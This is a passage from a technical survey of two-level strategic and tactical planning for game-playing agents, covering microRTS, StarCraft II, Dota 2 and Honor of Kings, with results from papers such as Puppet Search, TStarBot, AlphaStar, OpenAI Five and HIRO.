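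The experiments also tested how long the agent should keep a plan. The versions in the table spent five seconds working out each new plan while they carried out the old one. On the competition maps, the version that chooses only a type of soldier won 83.0% this way, but 65.7% when it made a new plan for every order. On the 8×8 map, the version that also decides about a second base did better when it made a new plan for every order, winning 63.8% instead of 22.6%. Actions have consequences sooner on a small map, so a five-second-old plan may no longer suit the position.

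### Two searches in one agent

Barriga, Stanescu and Buro (2017), in *Combining Strategic Learning and Tactical Search in Real-Time Strategy Games*, joined the two methods. In each frame, their agent goes through these steps:

1. It picks out the units of both sides that are close to an enemy. If there are none, the strategic part gets all of the available time.
2. If there are some, it divides the 100 milliseconds. Puppet Search worked best with 20, which left 80 for NaïveMCTS.
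3. The strategic part chooses one of four scripts, and that script gives orders to every unit, including those in combat.
4. NaïveMCTS looks for better orders for the units in combat, using a copy of the game that contains only the units from step 1.
5. The agent merges the two sets of orders. If a unit has an order from each part, the tactical one replaces the strategic one.

While soldiers fight at the enemy's base, the script keeps workers gathering and the barracks training. This leaves NaïveMCTS with fewer units to consider, and a short playout is much more likely to reach the outcome of a fight than the outcome of marching or constructing a building.

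The chosen script is the directive z, but NaïveMCTS does not receive it. It searches the same way whether the agent is rushing with workers or building heavy soldiers. The strategy can influence a fight only through the units the agent has built and where it has sent them. This separation makes the two parts easy to combine, but the strategic part cannot call off an attack once the soldiers are fighting.

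A second version replaced the strategic search with a neural network. The researchers collected positions from games between programs, ran Puppet Search on each one for ten seconds and trained the network to predict which script the search would choose. The network's first prediction was correct 73% of the time, and the correct script was among its top two 95% of the time. The network needs only about 3 milliseconds, which leaves almost all the available time for NaïveMCTS.

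Ten agents then played a tournament on maps of 128 by 128 squares, with 60 starting positions for each pairing. The average scores in percent were:

| Strategic part | Alone | With NaïveMCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Puppet Search | 68.6 | 84.0 |
| Neural network | 60.0 | 88.3 |
| None | – | 13.3 |

NaïveMCTS alone came last, behind even the weakest script. But adding it to the network raised the network's score by 28 points, and the combined agent won every game against the network alone. Both agents used the same network for strategy, so the difference came from the tactical search. NaïveMCTS could evidently fight well enough, but on a large map it needed something else to run the economy and bring its soldiers to the battle.

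Puppet Search gained less, and its results varied by opponent. Its score against the script that builds heavy soldiers rose from 69.2% to 94.2%, but its score against the three-rush task network fell from 96.7% to 90.0%.

### Why the faster imitation did better

When the network and Puppet Search each played alone, the network was the weaker strategist, scoring only 36.7 in their direct games. But Puppet Search had 100 milliseconds per frame in those games, and in the combined agent it has only 20 during a fight. Dividing the agent's time doesn't weaken the network, because the long searches took place during training, where each example came from a 10-second search. The network also leaves NaïveMCTS about 97 milliseconds instead of 80. Barriga and colleagues did not test how much each of these advantages contributed.

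The evidence that the network version is better than the Puppet Search version is weaker than the evidence for combining the two levels. The network version scored 56.7 in their matchup, which is 34 points out of 60 if each starting position counts once. Two equally strong agents could easily produce that margin by chance. When neither used tactical search, Puppet Search outscored the network in both of the paper's tournaments that included the two, with 55.8 in one and 63.3 in the other.

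The network version also did worse against two of the weaker opponents. It scored 74.2 against the script that rushes with workers and 72.5 against the three-rush task network, while the Puppet Search version scored about 90 against both. The researchers attributed this to a strategic mistake by the network. Tactical search had raised the network's scores from 61.7 and 57.5, so better fighting made up for only part of the mistake.

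All four scripts are rushes, so the strategic part mainly decides which units to attack with. It can switch between scripts, but it cannot discover a strategy that needs a script outside these four. The game is also much simpler than StarCraft, and it has no fog of war, so the agent never has to guess what the enemy is building. The network removes the need for a simulator only in the strategic part and only during play. NaïveMCTS still needs one in every fight. The researchers left the network's performance on maps outside its training data to later work.

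### Two-level search after 2017

The Puppet Search version competed in the first microRTS competition in 2017 as StrategyTactics. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) reports that it won the main track with a win rate of 0.682. A script that rushes with light soldiers came second with 0.672. Each program played 560 games, so the lead was fewer than six wins.

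The light rush came first on the four maps the organisers had published in advance, and NaïveMCTS came first on the four secret maps, which had unusual starting positions. StrategyTactics led neither group, but it was more consistent and won with the best average over both. It also won a second track in which some events were random, by 0.655 to 0.643. A program that had learned to select strategies beat plain Puppet Search on the published maps while using very little computing time, and Ontañón and colleagues suggested that this program might work better in combination with NaïveMCTS.

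Moraes and Lelis developed the idea of searching more finely for some units than for others. They restrict most units to scripted moves and let a chosen few make any legal move. They proved that the best strategy with these restrictions is at least as good as the best one when the same scripts restrict every unit. One of their algorithms first improves the choice of scripts. If it finds no further improvement and still has time, it fixes the scripted units' moves and searches for better moves for the free units. In simulated battles, their algorithms clearly beat earlier methods that restrict all units. *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Real-Time Strategy Games* later tested such algorithms in microRTS. In a doctoral thesis, Neufeld (2020) combined a long-term planner with faster methods, one of them Monte Carlo tree search, in two fast-changing video game environments. The combined agents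 had to replan less often and completed more of their plans than agents that only planned.

The leading approach in the competition had changed by 2023, when an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning won. The MicroRTS AI competition (2025) still gave programs a simulator, and its main track had no fog of war and no randomness. The MicroRTS LLM Competition (2026) tests language models against six reference programs on maps of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 squares. In 2017, NaïveMCTS won more than half its games on maps of those sizes without any strategic level, so the language-model contest probably tests unit control more than long-range planning.

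## Learning both levels by reinforcement

Without a simulator like the one in microRTS, agents for the full game of StarCraft have had to learn from their own games. DeepMind's early baseline agent, which issued commands by clicking on the screen much as a human does, never beat Lv1, the easiest of StarCraft II's ten built-in opponents. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with two learned levels that won 93 of 100 games against Lv7, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

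### A controller and two sub-policies

The agent's upper level is a neural network called the controller, which picks one of two sub-policies every 8 seconds. The base sub-policy constructs buildings and trains units, and the battle sub-policy commands the army. Until the controller chooses again, the chosen sub-policy picks one macro-action per second, each a fixed bundle of elementary commands. A game lasts at most 15 minutes, so the controller makes at most 113 decisions and the sub-policies together make at most 900.

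The directive z only identifies a sub-policy. The controller chooses whether to work on the base or the army for the next eight seconds, and its strategy results from the sequence of these choices. It has no single option for a strategy such as a rush. One trained agent produced workers until it had almost as many as it could use, then switched to soldiers and attacked once it had enough.

Training repeats four steps:

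1. The current networks play 100 games, which takes about four minutes on one machine with 4 graphics processors and 48 processor threads.
2. After each macro-action, the program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a buffer that belongs to the sub-policy that acted.
3. After eight macro-actions, it adds up the eight rewards and stores the sum as the reward for the controller's choice.
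4. When the games are over, it updates each network from that network's own buffer and then empties the buffers.

The updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how much each update can change a policy. As in the general formula, the learning signal splits into a sum for each level, but here each level has its own rewards as well as the result of the game. In the best version, a sub-policy's immediate rewards depend on the numbers of buildings and of units such as workers and soldiers. At the end of the game, all the networks also receive a reward based on whether they won or lost, and a penalty for taking long.

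### Macro-actions from replays

To construct a building, a player selects a worker, orders it to build, and then sends it back to the minerals. Experienced players carry out such sequences without thinking about each step. Pang and colleagues searched for these sequences in recordings of expert games with PrefixSpan, an algorithm that finds frequent sequences of operations. They ranked the sequences by frequency and removed duplicates and those that only moved the camera or selected units. This made the set of actions about ten times smaller.

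The mining identified useful bundles of commands, but the researchers still had to code each one by hand. They also had new buildings placed at random locations where they would fit, because most locations made little difference.

They tried three versions of the battle sub-policy:

- The *fixed rule* has a single action, which sends the army to a list of positions near the minerals, where enemy bases have to be. The game's automatic movement and targeting do the rest.
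- The *network* sends the whole army to attack a position, pulls it back to a position, or does nothing.
- The *mixture* is the same network, except that one of its outputs triggers the fixed list of positions.

None of these controls individual soldiers, so the agent learned very little of what players call micro. The table gives win rates in percent over 100 games against each opponent.

| Battle sub-policy | Lv1 | Lv3 | Lv5 | Lv7 | Lv8 | Lv9 | Lv10 |
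|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100 | 94 | 95 | 78 | 70 | 73 | 60 |
| Network | 98 | 45 | 39 | 66 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Mixture | 100 | 99 | 100 | 93 | 74 | 71 | 43 |

Many of the games the network did not win were draws, because it sometimes failed to find the enemy's last hidden building. The fixed list of positions solves that problem, which explains much of the mixture's advantage. The plain rule did about as well as the mixture, or better, against the cheating opponents (Lv8 to Lv10), which none of the agents had met in training.

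The game was also much narrower than the one people play. The agent always played Protoss against Terran on one small map, built only two types of soldier (zealots and stalkers), and never opened a second base.

An untrained agent loses nearly every game against Lv7, so it gets little positive feedback to learn from. Pang and colleagues therefore trained theirs against Lv2, then Lv5, then Lv7, starting each stage with the networks from the previous one. Because the agent was divided into modules, they could also keep the controller and base sub-policy they had trained with the fixed rule when they replaced that rule with the battle network. The battle network then learned faster than an agent that started from scratch.

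### When the lower level changes under the upper one

At first Pang and colleagues updated all the networks after every batch of games. This worked against weak opponents, but against strong ones training was sometimes unstable. The result of a controller's choice depends partly on the lower level's policy, π_T, which changes with every update, so to the controller it is as if the rules of the game kept changing.

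Suppose the army wins 30% of its attacks, and the controller learns from 100 games that it should attack less. In the same update, the battle sub-policy improves enough to win 60%. The controller now avoids attacking just when attacking has become a good idea. The battle sub-policy also becomes outdated when the controller changes, because it has practised with armies of the size that the old controller sent.

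Pang and colleagues solved this by alternating the updates, training the controller while the sub-policies stayed fixed and then the reverse. The win rate against Lv7 then rose steadily, but training took more games because each batch trained only part of the agent. Smaller updates also made training more stable, but they slowed it and sometimes progress stopped. In one comparison, an agent that had got stuck improved quickly once the researchers continued its training with alternating updates.

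A more drastic solution is to keep the lower level fixed while the upper level learns. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) contains a short proof that if the lower level has no learnable parameters, the upper level faces an ordinary problem with fixed probabilities and rewards. Designers can also train the lower level first and then freeze it. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated fighter aircraft first learn three low-level policies against increasingly hard opponents, and a commander then learns when to use each.

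A frozen lower level cannot learn a skill that a new strategy would need. Levels trained separately may also work poorly together. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes this mismatch in robots whose planner proposes a series of images as subgoals and whose controller tries to reach them. Its remedy is to run both together, keep the successful attempts, and retrain the planner on the subgoals that the controller reached and the controller on the actions it took to reach them.

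*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the levels as two players, a leader and a follower. It proves that if one joint learning method settles, its solution is an equilibrium, meaning that neither level can increase its own reward by changing alone. This does not guarantee good play, because a level's own reward can differ from winning the game.

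### Rewards that lead away from winning

Pang and colleagues compared three kinds of reward. The result of the game worked well as a reward against weak opponents but poorly against Lv7. Blizzard's running score, which the game already calculates, gives constant feedback, but a higher score did not always go with more wins. Agents that trained on it against Lv2 kept raising their score and passed up good chances to attack the enemy's base. A hand-designed mixture of unit counts and the final result did best.

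The controller's reward is the sum of these rewards, so any fault in them also affects what it learns. The controller must also compare points earned from different activities. If eight seconds of construction happen to earn more points than eight seconds of fighting, it has an incentive to keep building even when an attack would win. The reward at the end of the game counteracts this, but only weakly if the points along the way are large.

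The researchers also removed the controller and let one policy choose among all the macro-actions. This did almost as well against weak opponents, which surprised them, but clearly worse against Lv7.

Some parts of the 2018 method proved unnecessary. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, describes an agent trained from scratch against the cheating opponents, with only wins and losses as its reward. The agent also had a third layer, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

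*TStarBots*, from Tencent, had already shown that the result of the game can be enough to learn from. Its first agent, TStarBot1, has one learned policy that picks from 165 macro-actions. Thirteen of these construct buildings, 22 produce units, 27 research upgrades and 3 manage resources. The other 100 send the soldiers in one of ten zones to attack one of ten zones. Hand-written rules decide which worker builds, where the building goes and how soldiers fight. The experiments used only three of the attack orders, so the agent chose among 68 actions, about once every two seconds.

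With wins, draws and losses as the only reward, TStarBot1 won at least 90% of its games against each of Lv1 to Lv9 and 81% against Lv10. Picking macro-actions at random won 13% of games against Lv1 and none against the rest, so the macro-actions alone were not enough to win. But the agent needed about 7 million games to reach a 75% win rate against Lv10, which the researchers played in a day or two on 3,840 processors. At their rate of 100 games every four minutes, Pang and colleagues would have needed more than six months to play that many games, so they had good reason to want earlier rewards.

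The second agent, TStarBot2, has two levels and does not learn. At the top level, one hand-written module chooses among five combat plans, such as rushing or building up the economy first, and another decides what to produce. Modules for combat, scouting, construction and resources take these commands from a queue and turn them into orders for individual units. TStarBot2 won at least 98% of its games against Lv1 to Lv9 and 90% against Lv10.

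By that measure the hand-written hierarchy was slightly better. Yet TStarBot1 won every informal game between the two, because it had learned to rush with zerglings and nobody had written a defence against that into TStarBot2. Human players also noticed the rush, and once they expected it they beat TStarBot1 consistently. It won only 2 of its 11 games against people. Beating all ten built-in opponents is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well an agent can choose a strategy. The agents played only Zerg against Zerg on a single map, and the built-in opponents have far fewer plans than people do.

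### Copying strategy from human players

Another group at Tencent, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2018), trained agents for Honor of Kings without using rewards, in *Hierarchical Macro Strategy Model for MOBA Game AI*. In this game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Defensive turrets guard three lanes that lead to each base, and the areas between the lanes contain monsters that give gold and experience.

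Wu and colleagues doubted that reinforcement could teach strategy here, because a good plan earns a reward only if the agent also carries it out well, which is itself hard to learn. So they trained a network on about 300,000 recorded games by strong players to predict what those players would do next. Both levels then have a fixed target, so neither has to adjust to changes in the other as it learns.

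The recordings contain movements and attacks but not intentions, so the researchers had to infer where each player was heading. They divided the map into 144 squares and assumed that players were heading to the square where they next attacked. The *attention layer* of the network predicts the square of the next attack, and its output goes to a lower network that controls the hero.

The *phase layer* predicts which of 14 major targets (turrets, the base and the big monsters) the player will attack next. Suppose a player kills two small monsters, then some of the enemy's foot soldiers, and then a turret. The attention label changes with each attack, but the phase label is the turret throughout. The lower network does not receive the phase prediction, but learning to make it improves the parts of the network that both layers share.

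Each hero also needs to know what the others intend. During training, each agent also receives its teammates' true next squares. During play these squares are unknown, so the agent receives the ones its teammates' networks predict.

The team of five agents won 48.3% of 250 games against human teams with an average rank in the top 1%. It was better at strategy than at fighting. It destroyed an average of 2.5 more turrets than the humans in the first ten minutes, but it made about 15% fewer kills over the game and its lead shrank.

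Wu and colleagues then removed one part at a time and played the full version against each reduced one. The full version won 75% of its games against a version without the macro-strategy layers, 65% against one without the phase layer and 62.5% against one without communication. Each figure comes from only 40 games. The 75% result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but two equal teams would fairly often produce a result as lopsided as the 25 to 15 score against the version without communication. The agents without macro-strategy fought whatever was near and seldom went to help a teammate.

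The inferred intentions are sometimes wrong, because a player may run into an enemy on the way to somewhere else. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts only places where a player kept attacking. It uses a finer grid of 576 squares and also predicts the hero's next position nearby, such as a bush to wait in. Its agent learns strategy and control together in one network, without the phase layer or the explicit communication, and was competitive with players of the game's highest rank.

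### Two levels within one fight

Local rewards cause less trouble when the game consists only of a fight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies StarCraft II battles between equal teams of four or eight marines. There is no economy, so both levels of the method are tactical.

The upper level decides how many groups to split the soldiers into, from one to eight if there are eight soldiers. A standard clustering method then puts nearby soldiers in the same group. The lower level gives each group one of eleven scripts, such as attacking the nearest enemy, retreating or luring the enemy forward. Both levels decide again every ten frames.

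Both levels choose actions using a table rather than a neural network. The table lists the expected total reward for every action in every state. This is practical only if there are few states, so the program first simplifies the battlefield. It draws an *influence map*, a grid on which each friendly soldier adds 16 points to its own square and fewer to the squares around it, down to 1 at a distance of three squares. Enemy soldiers subtract the same amounts. The program then turns the grid into a coloured picture and keeps only a short code for how much of each colour the picture contains. Two positions with the same formation in different places therefore get the same code.

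The upper level's reward is its side's remaining health minus the enemy's. The lower level gains one point for each percent of health the enemy loses and loses one point for each percent its own side loses. It also gains or loses 5 points for each death and 10 points when the lead changes.

The researchers compared this agent with six deep-learning methods. The best of these, a multi-agent version of PPO (MAPPO), won every test game in all six scenarios. The two-level agent won between 98.5% and 100% of games in five scenarios and 92.5% in the hardest. Its final score was higher than MAPPO's in two scenarios and lower in four.

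Compared with simpler versions of itself, the agent did much better. These are the win rates in the hardest scenario:

| Version | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Both levels, with influence map | 92.5 |
| Both levels, without influence map | 48.5 |
| One script for the whole team, with influence map | 22.1 |
| One script for the whole team, without influence map | 37.0 |

The last figure varied by 37 points in either direction between runs, so the order of the bottom two rows means little. The results are good evidence for splitting the soldiers into groups when the agent has to use scripts and lookup tables. They do not show that two levels are better than one in general, since MAPPO has one level and won everything. People can also read the lookup tables, which show that in one scenario concentrating fire on the most dangerous enemy works well with two groups.

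### Sub-policies that turn into one

A hierarchy is of little use if its sub-policies all do the same thing, or if the controller uses only one of them. The second problem can arise by accident in a training loop like that of Pang and colleagues, where a sub-policy learns only from the periods when the controller chooses it. If one sub-policy does slightly better early on, the controller picks it more often, so it gets more practice and the others fall further behind.

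*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two countermeasures with simulated robots that wrestle, fence, box or play air hockey against earlier versions of themselves. The upper level picks one of five or six skills every ten steps. Both levels learn at the same time, so the lower level can learn new skills when new strategies require them. The upper level receives the game's reward plus a bonus for spreading its choices over all the skills.

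That bonus alone would not make the skills different, so the lower level gets its own reward. A second network predicts which skill is running from the state of the robot's body, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct skill. If five skills look the same, that probability is 1/5 and the reward is −1.61, rising toward 0 as the skill becomes easier to identify. All the skills remained in use in the trained robots. Four people each played five games against the wrestling robot and won 2 of the 20.

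In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the same problem in microRTS by giving every directive a test. The upper level, the strategist, issues four commands at a time, covering the economy (4 options), the type of soldier (6), the army's posture (4) and the use of workers (2), for a total of 192 combinations. The lower level, the executor, is a network that controls all the units.

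Each command has a condition for success. "Grow", for example, requires at least one more worker within 300 time steps. The executor learns from the game's rewards plus a separate reward for each command, and the weight λ of a command's reward depends on how often it succeeds:

λ ← λ + 0.01 · (0.8 − success rate)

A command's weight rises if it succeeds less than 80% of the time and falls if it succeeds more often, within fixed limits. This keeps the executor from ignoring a command just because something else in the game brings more reward.

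The strategist records how often each combination has won against each type of opponent, and guesses the current opponent's type from what it has observed. It chooses by *Thompson sampling*, drawing a random win rate for each combination from the range that the record makes plausible and favouring combinations with high draws. Combinations with little data have a wide range, so they are still tried occasionally. After a game, the strategist divides the win or loss among the combinations according to how long each was in force. Older results gradually lose weight because the executor keeps changing. Even late in training, 40% of the games use random commands, so the executor continues to practise those that the strategist rarely chooses.

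By the end of training, every command succeeded at least 75% of the time. Leenders and colleagues then tested whether the commands had any effect by freezing the executor, bringing it to the middle of a game and changing one command.

| Command | What they measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | new workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Heavy | share of heavy soldiers among new ones | 0% | 100% |
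| Offense | army's position (0 = own base, 1 = enemy base) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass | share of workers in the enemy's half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The commands for the economy and for soldier types worked, but those for posture and workers had no effect. The executor had come to behave the same way under all four postures, though the success rates did not show this. "Offense" had passed its test in training because the strategist could issue it only when there was already an army, and by then the executor usually met the test's condition anyway. The soldier-type commands worked partly because of how the network was built, since a separate part of it receives only that command and sets which soldiers to train.

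As a baseline, the researchers trained a flat policy with the same basic network, number of steps and opponents. Both agents then played 100 games against each of twelve programs on one of the training maps. Most of the programs were too weak to show a difference between the agents, so the table gives win rates, in percent and without draws, against only the four strongest. The last column shows the executor following one set of commands for the whole game. The researchers chose this set for each opponent in separate trial games.

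| Opponent | Flat policy | Strategist and executor | Executor with fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI (2023 competition winner) | 1.0 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| TMA (2024 competition winner) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| agent_sota (an earlier PPO network) | 61.2 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| obiBotKenobi (2023 runner-up on the public maps) | 54.5 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

The two-level agent coped much better than the flat policy with RAISocketAI and obiBotKenobi, which neither agent had met in training. It also beat the flat policy in 97 of 100 direct games. But the fixed commands did about as well as the strategist against every opponent. One set of commands, "grow" with light soldiers, was close to the best choice against nearly all of them, and in fresh games, picking the best set for each opponent brought no measurable gain over it. Leenders and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from training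 the executor with commands, not from changing strategy during play. Some of the improvement could also come from luck, since each agent had only one training run, or from a difference in the networks, since the flat policy lacked the separate part that chooses soldiers.

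## Strong agents without separate levels, and what a hierarchy adds

Leenders and colleagues trained a flat policy for microRTS that lost nearly every game against their two-level agent. Yet the two best-known agents for complex real-time games, AlphaStar for StarCraft II and OpenAI Five for Dota 2, had no strategic controller and used the same network to plan ahead and control the units. Their success is the main objection to giving an agent two levels. Both depended on some extra structure, but much of it served only to make the agents try different strategies during training.

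### AlphaStar

Oriol Vinyals, the player whom Skynet nearly beat in 2011, later helped lead the DeepMind team that built AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's neural network, which receives everything the agent has observed and done since the start of the game. A long short-term memory (LSTM) carries information from one step to the next, so the network can take account of a building that a scout saw minutes ago. At each step, the network chooses one of about 10^26 possible commands by picking, in turn, the type of action, the units that carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before looking at the game again.

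AlphaStar's policy has the form π(a | s, z), like the tactical factor of a two-level policy. The variable z summarises one human player's strategy by listing the first 20 buildings and units the player made and recording which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. AlphaStar never learns to choose z. In training, the program draws z at random from recorded human games, so the strategic factor π_S is a fixed sample of what people have played. In the test games against people, the researchers left z out and the network settled on its own strategy.

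The summaries helped AlphaStar discover strategies. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. If it builds aircraft instead, it plays worse at first because it doesn't know how to use them, so reinforcement steers it back to ground troops. Discovering that aircraft can win takes a precise sequence of commands over thousands of steps, which random variation almost never produces.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore used human games in three ways. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, it then received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained network. In some games it also earned extra reward for building the items listed in z. They tested how much each step helped in a simpler setting, with one map and only Protoss players.

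| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement after imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

On this scale, an agent that never acts has a rating of 0 and the easiest built-in opponent has 418. Reinforcement learning alone therefore produced an agent weaker than that opponent. Adding z raised the rating by 140 points and adding the penalty raised it by 380, so human play in general helped AlphaStar more than following a given strategy did.

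The choice of opponents also mattered. An agent that plays only against itself can go round in circles, learning to beat a rush, then learning to beat its own defence, and then losing to rushes again. AlphaStar trained in a league of twelve learning agents and their frozen earlier versions. Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone, and nine exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league. In the simpler setting, adding the exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, twice the gain from z.

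Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips. The three main agents then played 90 games on Blizzard's online matchmaking service and won 61. They reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. After imitation training alone, AlphaStar had rated above 84%. It played under anonymous accounts, so we cannot tell from these games how it would do against people who could study its habits, as players did with TStarBot1.

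One result suggests that learning tactics can come at the expense of learning strategy when a single network does both. AlphaStar can issue at most 22 commands every five seconds. When the researchers doubled this limit, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411. They think the agent may have learned more about fine control and less about different strategies.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a five-against-five game much like Honor of Kings, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's agent for the game. A separate copy of the same 159-million-parameter LSTM network controls each of the team's five heroes. The network acts 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game, and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions each time.

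OpenAI Five learned without data from human games. It used PPO and played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Its rewards covered resources, kills and deaths as well as winning. OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long games to require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning.

Berner and colleagues lengthened the period over which rewards count. If each step lasts 0.133 seconds, a discount factor γ gives a horizon of about 0.133 / (1 − γ) seconds, so γ = 0.9993 gives roughly three minutes. A skilled agent with this horizon improved further when they continued its training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. A flat policy, one without separate levels, had evidently learned which actions lead to rewards thousands of steps later.

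In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it, a total of 42 times.

Scripts still made some of OpenAI Five's strategic decisions. They set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and they controlled the courier that delivers items. Choosing what to buy with limited gold is much like choosing what to produce in StarCraft. Berner and colleagues believed that the agent could eventually do better without these scripts, but they reached their goal before removing the scripts. They also simplified the game by allowing only 17 of its 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units.

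Training also included something close to a directive. In the 2018 version, the program randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes and, until a random time in the game, penalised it for leaving them. It also chose randomly among several item scripts. Like AlphaStar's z, the lane assignments made the agent practise strategies it might not have tried by itself, and they were absent when it played against people.

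Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans inside the network. They trained small additional networks to read the LSTM's memory and predict coming events, such as which enemy building a hero would attack. Many predictions were correct 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the additional networks predicted the towers in the middle of the map as targets 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy hero came to defend it.

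Raiman and colleagues see this as evidence that the agent plans. But the same method predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and the agent did not plan those attacks. The memory may partly record that an attack is likely in a given situation, without containing a decision to attack. A stronger test would be to change the memory and see whether the attack changes, much as Leenders and colleagues changed one command in the middle of a game.

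### Flat networks in microRTS

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five needed resources that few researchers have. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained a flat microRTS agent in about 60 hours on one machine with a single graphics processor. On the one map it had trained on, the agent could defeat every past competition program they tested.

RAISocketAI, the winner of the 2023 competition, extended this approach to more maps. The agent chooses among seven networks, mainly by the size and name of the map (Goodfriend, 2024, *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*). The chosen network then gives an order to every unit at every step. Training took the equivalent of 70 days on one graphics processor.

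In separate tests, RAISocketAI won most of its games on seven of the eight public maps. On the eighth and largest, a StarCraft map of 64 by 64 squares, it beat only a worker rush. Sending soldiers to attack immediately works well on the smaller maps, but building up an army first seems to work better on the largest. One of Goodfriend's later agents took about 3,500 steps per game there, compared with 925 on the next largest map.

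That later agent began by imitating Mayari, the 2021 competition winner, and then continued with reinforcement. These are the win rates in percent on the largest map:

| Opponent | RAISocketAI | Imitation of Mayari | Imitation, then reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rush | 0 | 63 | 88 |
| CoacAI (2020 winner) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Mayari (2021 winner) | 0 | 40 | 5 |

Through imitation learning, the agent learned a strategy that it had not found through reinforcement learning, as was also the case for AlphaStar. Further reinforcement learning then made the agent worse against the two stronger opponents. AlphaStar's training included a penalty for moving away from human play, which guards against this kind of decline, and Goodfriend suggests trying something similar.

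Map size also affected how large a network the agent could use. RAISocketAI's best network would probably have exceeded the competition's 100-millisecond limit on the largest maps, so Goodfriend used a faster network there, which had less training and performed much worse.

### Why a flat policy can be optimal

When every choice is a single action, the value equation for options becomes

V(s) = max_a E[ r + γ · V(s′) ]

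The right-hand side depends only on s, so an agent that knew these values could choose the best action at every step without remembering an earlier plan. For example, if an army is halfway across the map, the agent can work out whether pressing on is still best from the current state, including the army's position. If it isn't, following the old plan would be a worse choice.

So when the agent observes the full state, a hierarchy can't improve the best possible policy. But the equation doesn't provide a way to find that policy or show how many games the agent will need to find it. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) asked why agents with two levels learned tasks that flat agents could not.

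### Four tasks for a simulated robot

In the first task, their four-legged robot walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In the second, it has to push a large block aside to reach its target. In the other two, it pushes a small block to a target, once in the open and once in a maze.

The best two-level agent was HIRO, whose upper level chooses a nearby destination every ten steps. Its lower level moves the joints and earns more reward the closer the robot gets to the destination. HIRO did well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps. Nachum and colleagues considered four explanations:

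- **Longer steps in training.** The upper level makes a tenth as many choices, so it has fewer choices between an action and its reward and can learn the connection faster.
- **Longer steps in exploration.** Random choices take the robot farther if each one lasts. A robot that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends about 10 steps from its start. If it keeps each random direction for ten steps, it ends about 32 steps away.
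- **Meaningful actions in training.** It may be easier to learn the value of a destination than the value of a force on a joint.
- **Meaningful actions in exploration.** Trying random destinations may lead to more useful experience than trying random forces.

The researchers first tested the two time scales separately. HIRO's upper level normally chooses a new destination every ten steps and learns from ten-step periods. Changing the learning period made little consistent difference, provided it was longer than one step. Holding each destination for longer helped in three of the four tasks. Even when HIRO chose a new destination at every step, it often made progress where flat agents had failed, so longer steps could not fully explain its advantage.

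Next they trained a flat *shadow* agent alongside HIRO. It chose joint forces directly, but 30% of the experience it learned from came from HIRO and 70% from its own attempts. It performed about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. This suggests that learning about destinations instead of joint forces was not HIRO's main advantage, since the shadow agent did well without it.

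The shadow agent did best when it learned from rewards summed over three steps, which gives a flat agent much of the benefit of longer steps. It also needed the experience HIRO had gathered by exploring, since ordinary flat agents with the same kind of reward still made almost no progress.

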